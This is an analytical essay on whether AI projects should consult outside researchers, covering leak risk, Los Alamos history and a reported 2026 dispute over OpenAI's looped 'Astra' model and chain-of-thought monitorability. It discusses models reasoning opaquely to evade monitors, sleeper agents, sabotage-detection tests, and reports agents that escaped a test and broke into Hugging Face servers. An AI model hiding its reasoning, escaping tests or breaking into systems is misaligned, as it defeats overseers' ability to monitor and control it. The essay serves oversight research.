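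Closure protects a project's lead, but a lead is valuable only if the project has a use for it. In the exchange where he mentioned a gap of three months or two years, Yudkowsky attributed his pessimism mainly to technical difficulties. He thought that even if a handful of projects cooperated, they could do nothing to stop someone else from building AGI soon afterwards. If he is right, even perfect secrecy only delays the disaster unless somebody finds a safe design.

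### Rivals with spies and rivals without

Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project concedes that his proposals would let "various bad actors" find out some things sooner, but he thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate this downside. He expects the Chinese government to learn most of what matters through spying and hacking, even if it doesn't get the weights and code. He points out that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. He says that what the government would learn only from publication, such as the reasoning in a safety case, won't help it race faster.

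The claim about spies can be written as a formula. If a rival has a chance *q* of already knowing a secret and would otherwise need *m* months to discover it, a leak saves that rival (1 − *q*) × *m* months on average. For a method that would take twelve months to rediscover, a leak saves an average of 2.4 months for a government with an 80 per cent chance of having already stolen it, and 10.8 months for a company with a 10 per cent chance of already knowing it.

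So the reply is strong against a capable intelligence service and weak against everyone else. Rival companies can learn some secrets by hiring each other's staff and studying each other's products. A smaller company or state might lack both the contacts and the expertise to do this, yet have enough chips to use a good idea once it becomes public. A government that steals a secret also has good reason to keep it to itself, whereas a leak to the press gives it to everyone. Few terrorists or criminals could do much with an algorithmic secret, because they lack the hardware to train a frontier model. The main concern is that they might get weights or learn how to evade safeguards. Kokotajlo's plan withholds the weights for this reason.

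Bostrom offers some indirect support for Kokotajlo. He suggests that secrets may leak faster as the gap between leader and follower grows, and that it may be impossible to keep more than about one generation of weapons secret. If AI is similar, a leader that shuts out outside researchers and speeds up its work may mostly speed up its rivals too, and it loses less than it thinks by letting reviewers in.

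Whether Kokotajlo's claim about safety arguments holds depends on how much evidence they contain. An explanation of why a monitoring system should catch a misbehaving model does little to help someone train a stronger model. But Anthropic's redactions to METR's November study suggest that Anthropic thought evidence about its research speed would help competitors. Companies may overstate the danger, as Kokotajlo predicts, but a safety case for a system that speeds up AI research will probably have to include facts about how it does so.

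Some simple assumptions allow a test of premise 5. Suppose a leak destroys the project's chance of reaching a safe design in time, because rivals catch up and the project has to rush. Suppose also that the chance without outside help is 50 per cent. Six readers bring a 3 per cent risk of a leak, so consulting them is worthwhile if they raise the chance to more than about 51.5 per cent if nothing leaks. A hundred readers would have to raise it to more than 82 per cent, which seems hard to achieve.

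A project with no known safe route has less to lose from a leak. If its chance of success without help is only 10 per cent, a hundred readers need to raise it to just 16.5 per cent. This makes premise 5 easier to satisfy when people most want outside help. However, the calculation leaves out any harm that a leak does when the project would have failed anyway, such as bringing a rival's dangerous system forward by a year. It also doesn't support showing algorithmic secrets to ten thousand people, because a leak would then be certain.

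### How the plutonium bomb got its design

The Manhattan Project is the best-known case of a secret project that lacked a workable design and brought in outside experts. By mid-1944, its laboratory at Los Alamos had a sound plan for a uranium bomb, in which a gun would fire one piece of uranium into another to start the explosion. The same method was supposed to work for plutonium, but Emilio Segrè's group found that plutonium made in reactors releases so many stray neutrons that the reaction would start before the pieces came together. In July 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, gave up the plutonium gun while contractors were still building the enormous reactors meant to supply the plutonium.

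The alternative was implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides. Seth Neddermeyer, a physicist on the staff, had been testing the idea since 1943, but his explosions crushed metal cylinders into lopsided shapes. John von Neumann, a mathematician from Princeton who advised the laboratory part-time, knew about explosive charges from other military work. In the autumn of 1943 he suggested using much more explosive relative to the metal, to make the collapse faster and more even. He and Edward Teller also saw that the pressure would compress the plutonium, so the bomb would need less of it. Oppenheimer then gave implosion a much larger share of the laboratory's effort.

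Britain sent about two dozen scientists to Los Alamos. James Tuck, who had worked on armour-piercing weapons, proposed explosive lenses, which combine fast and slow explosives to shape the blast into a sphere closing in on the centre. Von Neumann helped design them. Rudolf Peierls brought a step-by-step method for calculating the blast wave, and Geoffrey Taylor warned that the boundary between light and heavy materials could become unstable when one pushed on the other. Robert Christy, a member of the staff, later reduced the danger of a lopsided collapse by proposing an almost solid core. The laboratory tested the design successfully on 16 July 1945.

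The Los Alamos case supports premise 2 better than the ELK contest does. Outsiders used knowledge from other fields to supply essential parts of the design that the staff lacked. But they were a few carefully chosen experts, and most of the British scientists moved to Los Alamos to work. Oppenheimer also let scientists inside the laboratory discuss the whole problem at regular meetings, although General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required.

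The British mission also included Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had been spying for the Soviet Union since 1941. Groves had accepted Britain's assurance that its people were reliable. Fuchs helped develop the theory of implosion under Peierls while passing the work to the Soviets. In June 1945 he gave his courier a description of the plutonium bomb, with a sketch and the main dimensions. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was nearly a copy of it.

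Historians usually estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Soviet physicists tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design in 1951, which fits that range. Even with the stolen design, they could not have moved much faster, because they also had to find uranium and build a reactor to make plutonium, and the reactor did not start until June 1948. Excluding the British would not have kept implosion secret. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist at Los Alamos, independently told Soviet intelligence about it, probably some months before Fuchs did. Having two sources also helped Soviet scientists, who had to consider whether the documents were a trick.

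If one man in a mission of about two dozen was a spy, the leak rate was around 4 per cent, eight times the figure in the table. One case is far too few for an estimate, but it shows that 0.5 per cent is not a pessimistic assumption when a hostile state is looking for recruits.

Secrecy could also be dangerous. Most workers at the plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which enriched uranium for the bomb, did not know what they were making. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at Los Alamos, later recalled that Segrè visited and saw workers moving tanks of uranium solution. The officers in charge knew roughly how much uranium a bomb required and believed the plant would never hold a dangerous amount. They had not been told that water slows neutrons, which makes them far more effective at splitting uranium. In solution, a small fraction of that amount could start a chain reaction and release deadly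 radiation. Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the physics to the plant's staff, although the army was reluctant, and engineers changed how they stored and handled the material.

Nobody at Oak Ridge could have asked for the missing fact, because nobody there knew it was missing. Segrè recognised the danger because he knew the physics and could see the tanks. An AI project that keeps its teams from sharing information might similarly leave the people who run a system unaware of a fault that another team has found. The fact Feynman brought to Oak Ridge was also safer to share than the design of the bomb, since it mostly helped people avoid an accident.

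The comparison with AI fails partly because a single test could show Los Alamos whether its bomb worked. Alignment has no comparable test, so an AI project would find outsiders' proposals much harder to judge than von Neumann's and Tuck's were.

The Soviet copy was also dangerous because it worked as intended. The fear about AI is that a rival who steals a method will build a system it cannot control, perhaps after leaving out the original project's safety measures. A leak might then harm the rival as much as everyone else.

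The Soviet Union took four years to turn what Klaus Fuchs gave it into an atomic bomb. A rival with a leaked algorithmic secret would still need chips and electricity, much as the Soviet Union needed uranium. But a rival who already has them could begin training within weeks, and one who stole the weights would already have a trained model.

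## How wider input can dilute attention to safety

Even if nothing leaks, consulting outside researchers can dilute a project's attention to its central safety problem. For an AGI project, that problem is how to keep control of a system more capable than the people who made it. Premise 6 is that the remaining benefit outweighs this loss of attention.

Staff who sort outside proposals have less time for safety research. Newcomers may replace the central problem with one that is easier or more familiar. As more groups add their concerns, the list of harms may grow until none has priority. Researchers who know they have an audience may also avoid work that would make them look bad.

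### The cost of sorting proposals

Suppose a project receives 1,000 proposals and a researcher needs two hours to read and judge each one. Reviewing them all would take 2,000 hours, or about one researcher's working year. Reviewing 10,000 would take about ten researchers a full year, which is a third of a staff of thirty.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many proposals are useful and how often the reader recognises a useful one. If 1 per cent are useful and the reader recognises half of those, the project finds five useful ideas, or one for every 400 hours of reading. The table shows the reading time per useful idea under other assumptions.

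| Share of proposals that are useful | Reader recognises half of them | Reader recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 80 hours | 400 hours |
| 1 per cent | 400 hours | 2,000 hours |
| 0.1 per cent | 4,000 hours | 20,000 hours |

If a staff researcher working alone would have one comparable idea a year, reading proposals saves time only when it takes less than 2,000 hours, a working year, to find each idea. Bad proposals that pass the first reading add to that time. If 2 per cent of the useless ones pass and each takes two weeks to refute, they add almost 1,600 hours of work per thousand proposals.

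An organisation may also become less likely to recognise a good idea as it receives more proposals. *Distant search, narrow attention* (Piezunka and Dahlander, 2015) studied how 922 organisations handled 105,127 suggestions from outsiders. The organisations paid less attention to unfamiliar suggestions, especially when they had more suggestions to handle. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Crowdsourcing Is Not a Numbers Game*, Piezunka compares this to returning from holiday to a full inbox and answering the easiest messages first. Many organisations also feel they have to act on a fixed share of suggestions, which favours small changes. An AI project could avoid such a quota, but its staff would still be short of time to assess proposals.

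Unfamiliar ideas are the main reason for asking outsiders, so failing to recognise them is a serious loss. But the loss would have to be very large to cancel the benefit of extra proposals. With the same share of useful proposals, a project that reads 1,000 instead of 100 finds fewer good ideas only if its chance of recognising each one falls more than tenfold. If that chance falls from 50 to 10 per cent, the project reads ten times as much and finds twice as many good ideas.

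Sorting through outsiders' reports of security flaws overwhelmed the maintainers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, even though a software bug is much easier to check than an alignment idea. The project used to pay for such reports, but its leader, Daniel Stenberg, ended the payments in January 2026 because too many of the reports were worthless text generated with AI. According to LWN, a news site about free software, he had first asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Public shaming helped, but not enough, and banned users could open new accounts the next day.

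According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the maintainers concluded that the rewards encouraged people to invent problems, causing "overload and abuse". They still welcome valid reports, and *curl Removes Bug Bounties* mentions more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to fixes. An AI project that offered money for safety ideas would probably attract a similar mixture. Ten thousand proposals may no longer mean that ten thousand people have thought about the problem. AI models could do the first round of sorting, but Stenberg (2026), in *Open Source Security in spite of AI*, lists AI tools that dismiss valid reports among the harms AI does to projects like his.

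Outsiders who work directly with the models take up staff time in other ways. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that a company has to set up technical, legal and physical safeguards for them, and that the employees who know how may be busy. They suggest appointing a liaison and following common standards, so that companies spend less time negotiating terms. Choosing a liaison who isn't a safety researcher spares the scarcest staff, but someone who understands alignment still has to judge the outsiders' ideas.

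### Shallow defences and deep ones

Yudkowsky's reasons for doubting that adding researchers helps come from two fictional dialogues about computer security between Coral, a security professional, and Amber, a philanthropist. One of them, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), takes the term "security mindset" from the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and divides it into two halves. The easier half, ordinary paranoia, means imagining attacks and blocking each one. The harder half, deep security, means finding the assumptions that might be false and redesigning the system so that it no longer depends on them.

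A programmer with ordinary paranoia, worried that somebody will steal a file of passwords, might encrypt the file and hide the key, then encrypt the key and hide that too. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to make it do so. A deeper solution is to store only a hash of each password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute from the password but very hard to reverse. The computer can then check passwords without storing them, and theft of the file matters much less.

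Adding more shallow defences may not help much, because a single attack can get past all of them. Coral imagines an amateur who applies twenty clever-looking codes one after another, only for an intern at the US National Security Agency to crack the result in an afternoon. A project that collected twenty partial fixes from outsiders could make the same mistake. Its staff might spend months comparing filters and tests without examining an assumption that all of them share.

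Yudkowsky also considers an AI project that worries its system could improve itself dangerously fast overnight and tries to estimate how fast. He would rather have the system stop after a set amount of improvement and wait for a programmer's approval, so that its safety doesn't depend on the estimate.

He thinks that ideas like these are "invented more rarely and by rarer people". He counts submitting one's work to other people's scrutiny as part of the easier half, though he still recommends it because others may see a problem from a different angle. But rarity alone is a reason to ask more people. If one contributor in a thousand has a deep idea, ten thousand will have about ten.

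The stronger part of his argument is that people who lack the deeper skill have trouble telling who has it, although those who have it notice when others don't. Coral makes this point in the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. People without the skill may hire somebody who merely talks impressively about risk. Even a good outside adviser would have to win an argument over every inconvenient measure, so Coral wants full-time experts with high authority, one of them a co-founder. Advice might improve a badly led project's odds from a million to one against to 200,000 to one against, but the project would still almost certainly fail.

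The dialogues offer little evidence for this. Coral points to websites that require capitals and numbers in a password instead of measuring how hard it is to guess, but their programmers may have chosen the rule that was easier to write. A reader of *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* describes a medical equipment company that put one of its developers in charge of security and sent him to training courses and hackers' conferences. After some years he could judge consultants' work and hire real experts. So an organisation may be able to learn to recognise security skill, though an AI project might not have years to do it. People can also adopt a deep idea that they could not have invented, as many programmers have done with password hashes.

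### How many harms count as safety

Other researchers want AI projects to consider more kinds of harm. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, report on the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists that Mozilla and Columbia University held in San Francisco in November 2024. They argue that the people an AI system affects know about failures and side effects that its developers miss, and that small groups of similar people miss many good ideas. Since a company's incentives often conflict with safety, they also want reviewers with different priorities. They would extend the discussion to climate change, warfare, policing and the algorithms used to decide who qualifies for benefits.

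One example is software that transcribes doctors' consultations. Researchers found racial commentary, violent language and imaginary treatments in the resulting medical records. A patient or a nurse could easily spot an invented treatment that the developer's tests had missed.

A critic of wide consultation could accept all this and still worry about priorities. François and colleagues describe one catalogue that compiles 777 risks from 43 earlier lists, and another with 314 categories. A staff of thirty that divided its time equally among the 777 risks would have about two weeks of one person's time a year for each. Nobody proposes that, and many entries probably overlap, but a project that collects everyone's concerns still has to decide which matter most.

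The two sides also mean different things by safety. François and colleagues define it broadly as the absence of harm from a system to people or the environment. They argue that nobody can assure a system's safety without considering its intended use, since schools and hospitals accept different levels of harm. Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo are mainly concerned with whether people can keep control of a system more capable than they are. The convening left alignment methods out of its map of safety tools, on the grounds that most are not specific to safety and need a longer discussion.

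This difference explains much of the disagreement about how many people to consult. A hospital tool's failures are scattered among thousands of patients and staff, so asking more of them brings in more facts. But they can't observe whether a far more capable system would conceal its aims. The convening therefore supports consulting widely about harms in use, but provides little evidence on whether doing so can help with control.

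Some measures would help with both the control problem and other concerns. François and colleagues want developers to document all the data and components that go into a model, partly because gaps in these records make it easier to poison training data or plant a "sleeper agent", hidden behaviour that appears only under certain conditions. The same records could help people investigate how a model acquired a goal its makers did not intend. When these concerns compete for staff, however, a compromise that gives every group something may leave few people to work on the control problem.

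### Working for an audience

Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project has proposed publishing all frontier AI research except the weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive details. It lists "safety theater" among the drawbacks. A company that can't hide its results may avoid research that could embarrass it, such as tests of how its models misbehave. It would have less to fear if only auditors and other companies saw the results. The AI Futures Project still prefers publication, mainly because it expects governments and companies to make better decisions when outsiders can examine the evidence.

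Anthropic's August risk report was more confident in public than in private, which suggests that Anthropic was more candid with a small audience but doesn't show that it avoided any research. Requiring every company to run and publish the same tests of misbehaviour would remove most of the advantage of not looking for failures, at least those the tests cover.

Outside researchers want the project to choose their ideas, which can affect what they propose. ScienMag's *Businesses unintentionally discourage diverse ideas* (2024) describes a study by Dahlander, Piezunka and Sanghyun Park of 1.44 million ideas that visitors submitted for improving organisations' websites. Everyone could see which ideas an organisation had chosen, and where it kept choosing similar ones, contributors gradually adjusted their proposals to match. ESMT Berlin's announcement of the same title adds that people who expected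 rejection stopped contributing, so the ideas may have become more relevant but less varied. Newcomers, who knew less about past choices, brought some variety back. A project that publicly rewards one line of alignment research may likewise stop hearing about the others.

### How closed groups lose focus

Defenders of consultation can reply that a small closed staff doesn't keep its attention on safety either. It has products to sell and deadlines to meet, and its members may share assumptions that none of them question. Kokotajlo imagines a hurried group that, without any distraction from outsiders, decides against retraining its system in a way that would let people monitor its thoughts.

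Yudkowsky's second dialogue describes the same kind of failure. Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods. Its head, Mr Topaz, fears a competitor will reach the market first, and the company plans to start thinking about security once it has a prototype and a small pilot market. Coral estimates that a secure version would take at least two more years or 50 per cent more development time, whichever is less, but Topaz rejects anything that would slow him down.

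Secrecy may even make commercial pressure worse. The AI Futures Project argues that each company has a reason to look for methods that would make its models' reasoning unreadable, because it fears a rival will gain an advantage from them first. If all research were public, nobody could keep that advantage, and everyone would see a rival's attempt. Publishing would help only if every serious competitor did it, since a company that published alone would still fear the others.

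Staff time is a rough way to compare the two sources of dilution. Suppose a project has thirty researchers, and commercial work leaves the equivalent of six working full-time on the central safety problem. Sorting 1,000 proposals would take one of those six a full year. Even if every proposal were useless, safety work would still gain staff time overall if the outsiders' criticism persuaded managers to move more than one researcher to it from commercial work. Sorting 10,000 proposals would take more time than the safety staff have.

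A project's team can measure how long it spends reading outside researchers' advice, and can stop at any time. Commercial pressure is harder for the team to notice because its members are used to it. Outside researchers also face pressure from funders, employers and the causes they support, but they don't all face the same pressures.

Very little direct evidence shows which source of dilution is larger. Piezunka and Dahlander studied ordinary companies and city governments, curl's maintainers were checking for bugs, and safety theatre is so far a prediction. No published study seems to compare how much attention an AI project paid to its central safety problem before and after it consulted outsiders. A project could start to fill this gap by recording how many hours its staff spend on outside proposals and how many of those proposals address the problem it asked about.

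### Narrower questions and fewer judges

A project can limit dilution by asking outside researchers a narrow question, as ARC did in the ELK contest. The entries may then be very similar, as ARC's were. If the project has misunderstood its problem, outside researchers will only improve its answers to the wrong question.

A fixed threat model is a written account of the failures a project wants to prevent and how they might happen. It would let the staff quickly set aside proposals about other harms, but it could also shut out the challenges to basic assumptions that Yudkowsky values most. Coral suggests stating the case for a system's safety as plain facts, without assuming that any part "works", and then asking whether one actually believes each of them. A project could publish its threat model in that form and invite outsiders either to address it or to show that one of its claims is false.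 This would let in some of the disagreement the project was trying to avoid, but the staff could check it.

Piezunka advises aiming for perhaps 100 ideas from an extremely varied group instead of 10,000 from the general public. Reading 100 proposals at two hours each takes about five weeks. But if only one contributor in a thousand has the idea the project needs, a group of a hundred has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a person. The organisers would also have to guess in advance which kinds of variety matter.

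Letting many people propose ideas while a small group decides would keep the project's aims from multiplying. The result would then depend on whether that group can recognise good ideas, and if its members are the same managers who feel the commercial pressure, outsiders will change little. The project could give one or two outsiders a full vote, which is closer to the authority Coral asks for than an adviser's role. But managers who can't tell who has the deeper skill might give those votes to the wrong people.

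## An outside design proposal and the dismissals at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that AI companies should avoid building models that reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning. An OpenAI employee passed it to colleagues, including the company's chief scientist. By early October OpenAI had dismissed that employee and two others. It accused them of mishandling sensitive information, and they dispute the accusation. The case tests the premises that an outsider can supply part of a safer design (premise 2), that the project will act on it (premise 4), and that the gain exceeds the harm from leaks (premise 5).

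### Reasoning in words or in numbers

Most language models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Each pass goes through a fixed stack of layers, which limits how many steps the model can perform in sequence. To reason for longer, the model has to write down intermediate steps and read them back, and people can read them too. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Wall Street Journal reporting reprinted by the Hindustan Times, quotes a former security lead at Meta who calls this a "happy coincidence".

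*Chain of thought monitorability*, a 2025 paper led by Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, urged developers to preserve people's ability to monitor models' chains of thought. Neither man worked at OpenAI yet. Their co-authors included Jasmine Wang and senior people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Constantin (2026) writes in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the co-authors, and that the paper asked developers to measure and report how well people could monitor their models. When the authors announced the paper, they warned that this kind of monitoring might not work for superintelligence, even if such a system still reasoned in English. They hoped it would allow more time to study capable models.

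In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Infobae's *Por qué Astra, la nueva IA de OpenAi, preocupa a expertos* (2026) reports that the agents' written reasoning was decisive in working out why they had acted as they did. This record is incomplete, because every model also does some reasoning that it never writes down.

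A looped transformer can do more of this hidden reasoning. It runs the same layers several times before it writes the next token. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* offers a way to measure the difference, adapted from a definition by Google DeepMind researchers. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of elementary calculations that a system can do without passing through readable text. For an ordinary transformer it is roughly

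*L* × (4⌈log₂ *h*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 17),

where *L* is the number of layers, *h* is the width of the model's internal state and *n* is the length of the text in tokens. The brackets mean rounding up. For example, a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160.

Running the whole stack twice doubles the depth to 10,320, the same as an ordinary model with 120 layers. Running the stack 64 times gives a depth of about 330,000. By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000. Some experimental designs carry their reasoning from one step to the next as numbers, which researchers call "neuralese". A thousand such steps in the example model would give a depth of more than 5 million.

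A little looping may therefore do no more harm than adding layers. But a company that has built a looped model may later be able to add more loops. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, did not know whether OpenAI's new model was much harder to monitor than earlier ones, but he worried that if OpenAI took the technique further, it would be able to eliminate readable reasoning altogether.

Competition could push companies that way, as the AI Futures Project has argued. In 2025, *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* reported an informal survey of technical AI safety people, whose median guess was that neuralese would be ten times as efficient by the time of AGI, though their answers varied enormously. The people who ran the survey think neuralese will probably win out if its true advantage is more than about threefold. Greenblatt addressed his proposal to the companies as a group.

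### From a shared link to a leak inquiry

Balesni posted a link to Greenblatt's draft in an OpenAI Slack channel with about two dozen members, including Pachocki. By August, Balesni and other staff had written a similar proposal, under which companies would agree not to pursue designs that stop people from seeing a model's written reasoning. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he then gave Greenblatt a version with company secrets removed.

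Greenblatt had a second link to OpenAI that summer, because METR had hired him as a contractor to help analyse the logs of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact for that investigation, talked with him on the company's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the technology news site The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. It reported that Astra, which OpenAI released a few days later, used a technique that improved its performance but revealed less of its thinking. Fortune (2026) identifies the technique as recurrent depth, another name for looping. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki called the report "confused", but he also worried about a race towards models that nobody can monitor.

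Within weeks OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff called in Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the security staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see their Signal chats with him. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. A week later, around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed all three.

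The researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees on 8 October, and OpenAI answered the next day.

### Two accounts of the dismissals

The three researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons for firing them, according to the Hindustan Times and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's reply |
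|---|---|---|
| Mikita Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He took this to mean that he had leaked company secrets, and denies it |
| Tomek Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Jasmine Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it immediately |

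Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders also cited the disappearing messages. Korbak calls such messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. He says OpenAI put nothing in writing and never told him which conversation it objected to. He believes he lost his job because he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. In CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, Balesni similarly says OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

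OpenAI denies that. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says its decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". It accuses the three of violating clear policies on sensitive information, and of a breach of trust beyond what their letter describes. It does not say what the breach was, because it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. About Wang, she said OpenAI had no problem with the access itself.

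According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three also deny being The Information's source. They say they followed the working norms of the time and coordinated with board members and top executives when dealing with outsiders. Greenblatt also denies being the source, and told the Journal that he never shares confidential information with reporters.

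Nobody has publicly identified the source. OpenAI has not published evidence that Balesni or Korbak gave Greenblatt anything he should not have had. Even if Balesni had permission to discuss the proposal, he could have broken a rule by using the wrong channel or sharing other information. The disappearing messages make this harder to settle because the researchers can't produce them to show that they followed the rules.

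The motive is just as uncertain. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so, which is some evidence that OpenAI tolerated open criticism. But it dismissed two of the best-known advocates of readable reasoning a month after an embarrassing report on that subject. They may also have broken a rule that managers would have overlooked in less troublesome employees. Wang had publicly called for slower AI development, but the reason she says OpenAI gave her has nothing to do with consulting outsiders, so her dismissal is weaker evidence about consultation than the other two.

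### A familiar danger and a new measure

OpenAI already knew of the danger Greenblatt raised. Its chief scientist had put his name to a paper about it the year before, and the people who led that paper now worked for him. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI helped found, also advises developers to prefer, other things being equal, designs that need written reasoning for long chains of thought. The staff proposal resembled Greenblatt's, but it is unclear how much of it the staff took from his draft and how much they would have written anyway.

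An outsider may still have been useful in proposing a joint commitment. If OpenAI asked its rivals to give up an efficient design, they might suspect it of trying to slow them down. They would have had less reason to suspect Greenblatt, who had no model to sell.

The terms of such a commitment are also difficult, and outsiders can help work them out. The 2026 online discussion *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* includes a proposal to judge models by results. Companies would use a model internally only if it could not complete difficult acts of sabotage without a monitor catching it, even after testers had trained it to try. A company could choose any design, as long as its monitor could still catch such sabotage.

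A participant in the discussion preferred a rule about the design itself. By the time a company can test a finished model, its staff have put a lot of effort and money into it, and they will tend to read ambiguous results in its favour. Such tests also cover only the kinds of misbehaviour people already know to look for. And an opaque design might do little harm at first but let hidden reasoning improve faster with each generation, so that the company would depend on the design by the time the trend was clear. The opposing argument was that it is easier to get a design withdrawn with evidence that it is harmful.

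Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published on 10 September, asks for less than either of these. It would let companies use opaque designs but have them report the opaque serial depth of all their most capable general models, including internal prototypes, with outside verification. Companies would also test whether models can learn to hide their reasoning, show outside experts the unredacted results, and publish a policy on how they weigh performance against readability.

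The depth measure is a better example for premise 2 than Greenblatt's warning. A company can calculate it from the planned architecture before training begins, when the design is still fairly easy to change. Reporting it also reveals little to competitors, since a company could give the figure as a multiple of some open model's depth without describing how its own model works. Redwood admits the measure is imperfect. It misses the extra danger when models that already do a lot of hidden reasoning begin to communicate with one another in numbers instead of words. It also overstates the concern about one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which Redwood attributes to a flaw in the measure's definition.

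### Agreement without a known change of design

OpenAI agrees with the letter that preserving readable reasoning "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". For premise 4, what matters is whether OpenAI builds anything differently as a result.

OpenAI wrote that its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" from the previous model, according to Mint's opinion column *Caution*. Redwood calls the drop substantial. It doesn't know why it happened, but thinks the public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture being a large part of the cause. OpenAI did limit the looping, so somebody there was willing to give up some performance for readability. No public evidence connects that decision with Greenblatt's draft, which probably came too late to affect a model that OpenAI released in September.

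It remains unclear whether any company has adopted his proposal or the staff version. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the commitments that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX made in a voluntary accord with the White House on 3 December. The companies will hire external auditors and set minimum standards for internal controls, and by the end of the year they will announce a process for monitoring their models' alignment. None of the listed commitments mentions readable reasoning, and a company could probably meet them all with a model that writes down very little of its reasoning.

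### The cost of a suspected leak

Competitors learned less from the report about Astra than they would have from a stolen training method, because academic researchers had already published a looped language model in 2025. The report did reveal that OpenAI thought the idea worth using in its flagship, which might still persuade a rival to try it. It also let outside safety researchers question a design that OpenAI had kept quiet about. The leak did real harm if it speeds up a race towards opaque models, but it could also lead to a rule against them, in which case it may have done more good than the consultation did.

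The leak may have had nothing to do with consultation, because an employee who never spoke to Greenblatt could have told the reporter. Even so, OpenAI lost three safety researchers after an inquiry into contact with an outsider. The earlier estimates of leak risk count only real leaks. But a project that consults widely also has more people to suspect when information gets out, and an inquiry can harm the project whether or not it finds the right person.

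Greenblatt's draft reached OpenAI's chief scientist without anyone revealing a company secret. The risk arose when Balesni took the staff version back to Greenblatt. A project can therefore collect design input from published or volunteered proposals quite safely, but it has to take more risk if it wants an outsider to say whether its own version would work.

### The Aschenbrenner case

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its Superalignment team, reportedly for leaking information, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a document of his own ideas about the safety and security measures AGI would require. He said he had checked it for anything sensitive before sending it to three outside researchers for comment, and that such sharing was normal at OpenAI at the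 time. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028.

Aschenbrenner also said that he would have received only a warning if he had not shared a memo about OpenAI's weak security with board members. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his departure.

In both cases an employee decided what to remove from a document, believed he was following normal practice, and later learned that the company no longer trusted him. But Aschenbrenner could name the sentence OpenAI objected to, so outsiders could judge whether it mattered. It forecast when AGI might arrive, which would hardly help a rival train a model. Balesni and Korbak say they never learned what information they had supposedly mishandled. Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of OpenAI, remarks that giving an explicit reason in 2024 made the company look worse. That gives a company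 some incentive to explain less next time, and explaining less leaves its remaining staff less able to tell what is allowed.

### Fear among the remaining staff

Suppose an employee talks to an outside researcher once a week, fifty weeks a year, and believes each conversation has a one in a thousand chance of getting them fired. By that estimate, their chance of dismissal within a year is about 5 per cent. At one in a hundred per conversation, it is about 39 per cent. Even a small perceived risk could stop many useful conversations, because the employee bears the risk alone while most of the benefit of a good conversation goes to other people.

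There is little evidence so far that this is happening at OpenAI. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues say they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He is a party to the dispute, and frightened colleagues are more likely to contact him. Mowshowitz noted that nobody at OpenAI had commented on the dismissals, perhaps out of fear, or only because they did not know what had happened. OpenAI says that many of its researchers already work productively with outside safety organisations, and it promises to embed more outside assessors. It has not published figures showing whether such contact has fallen.

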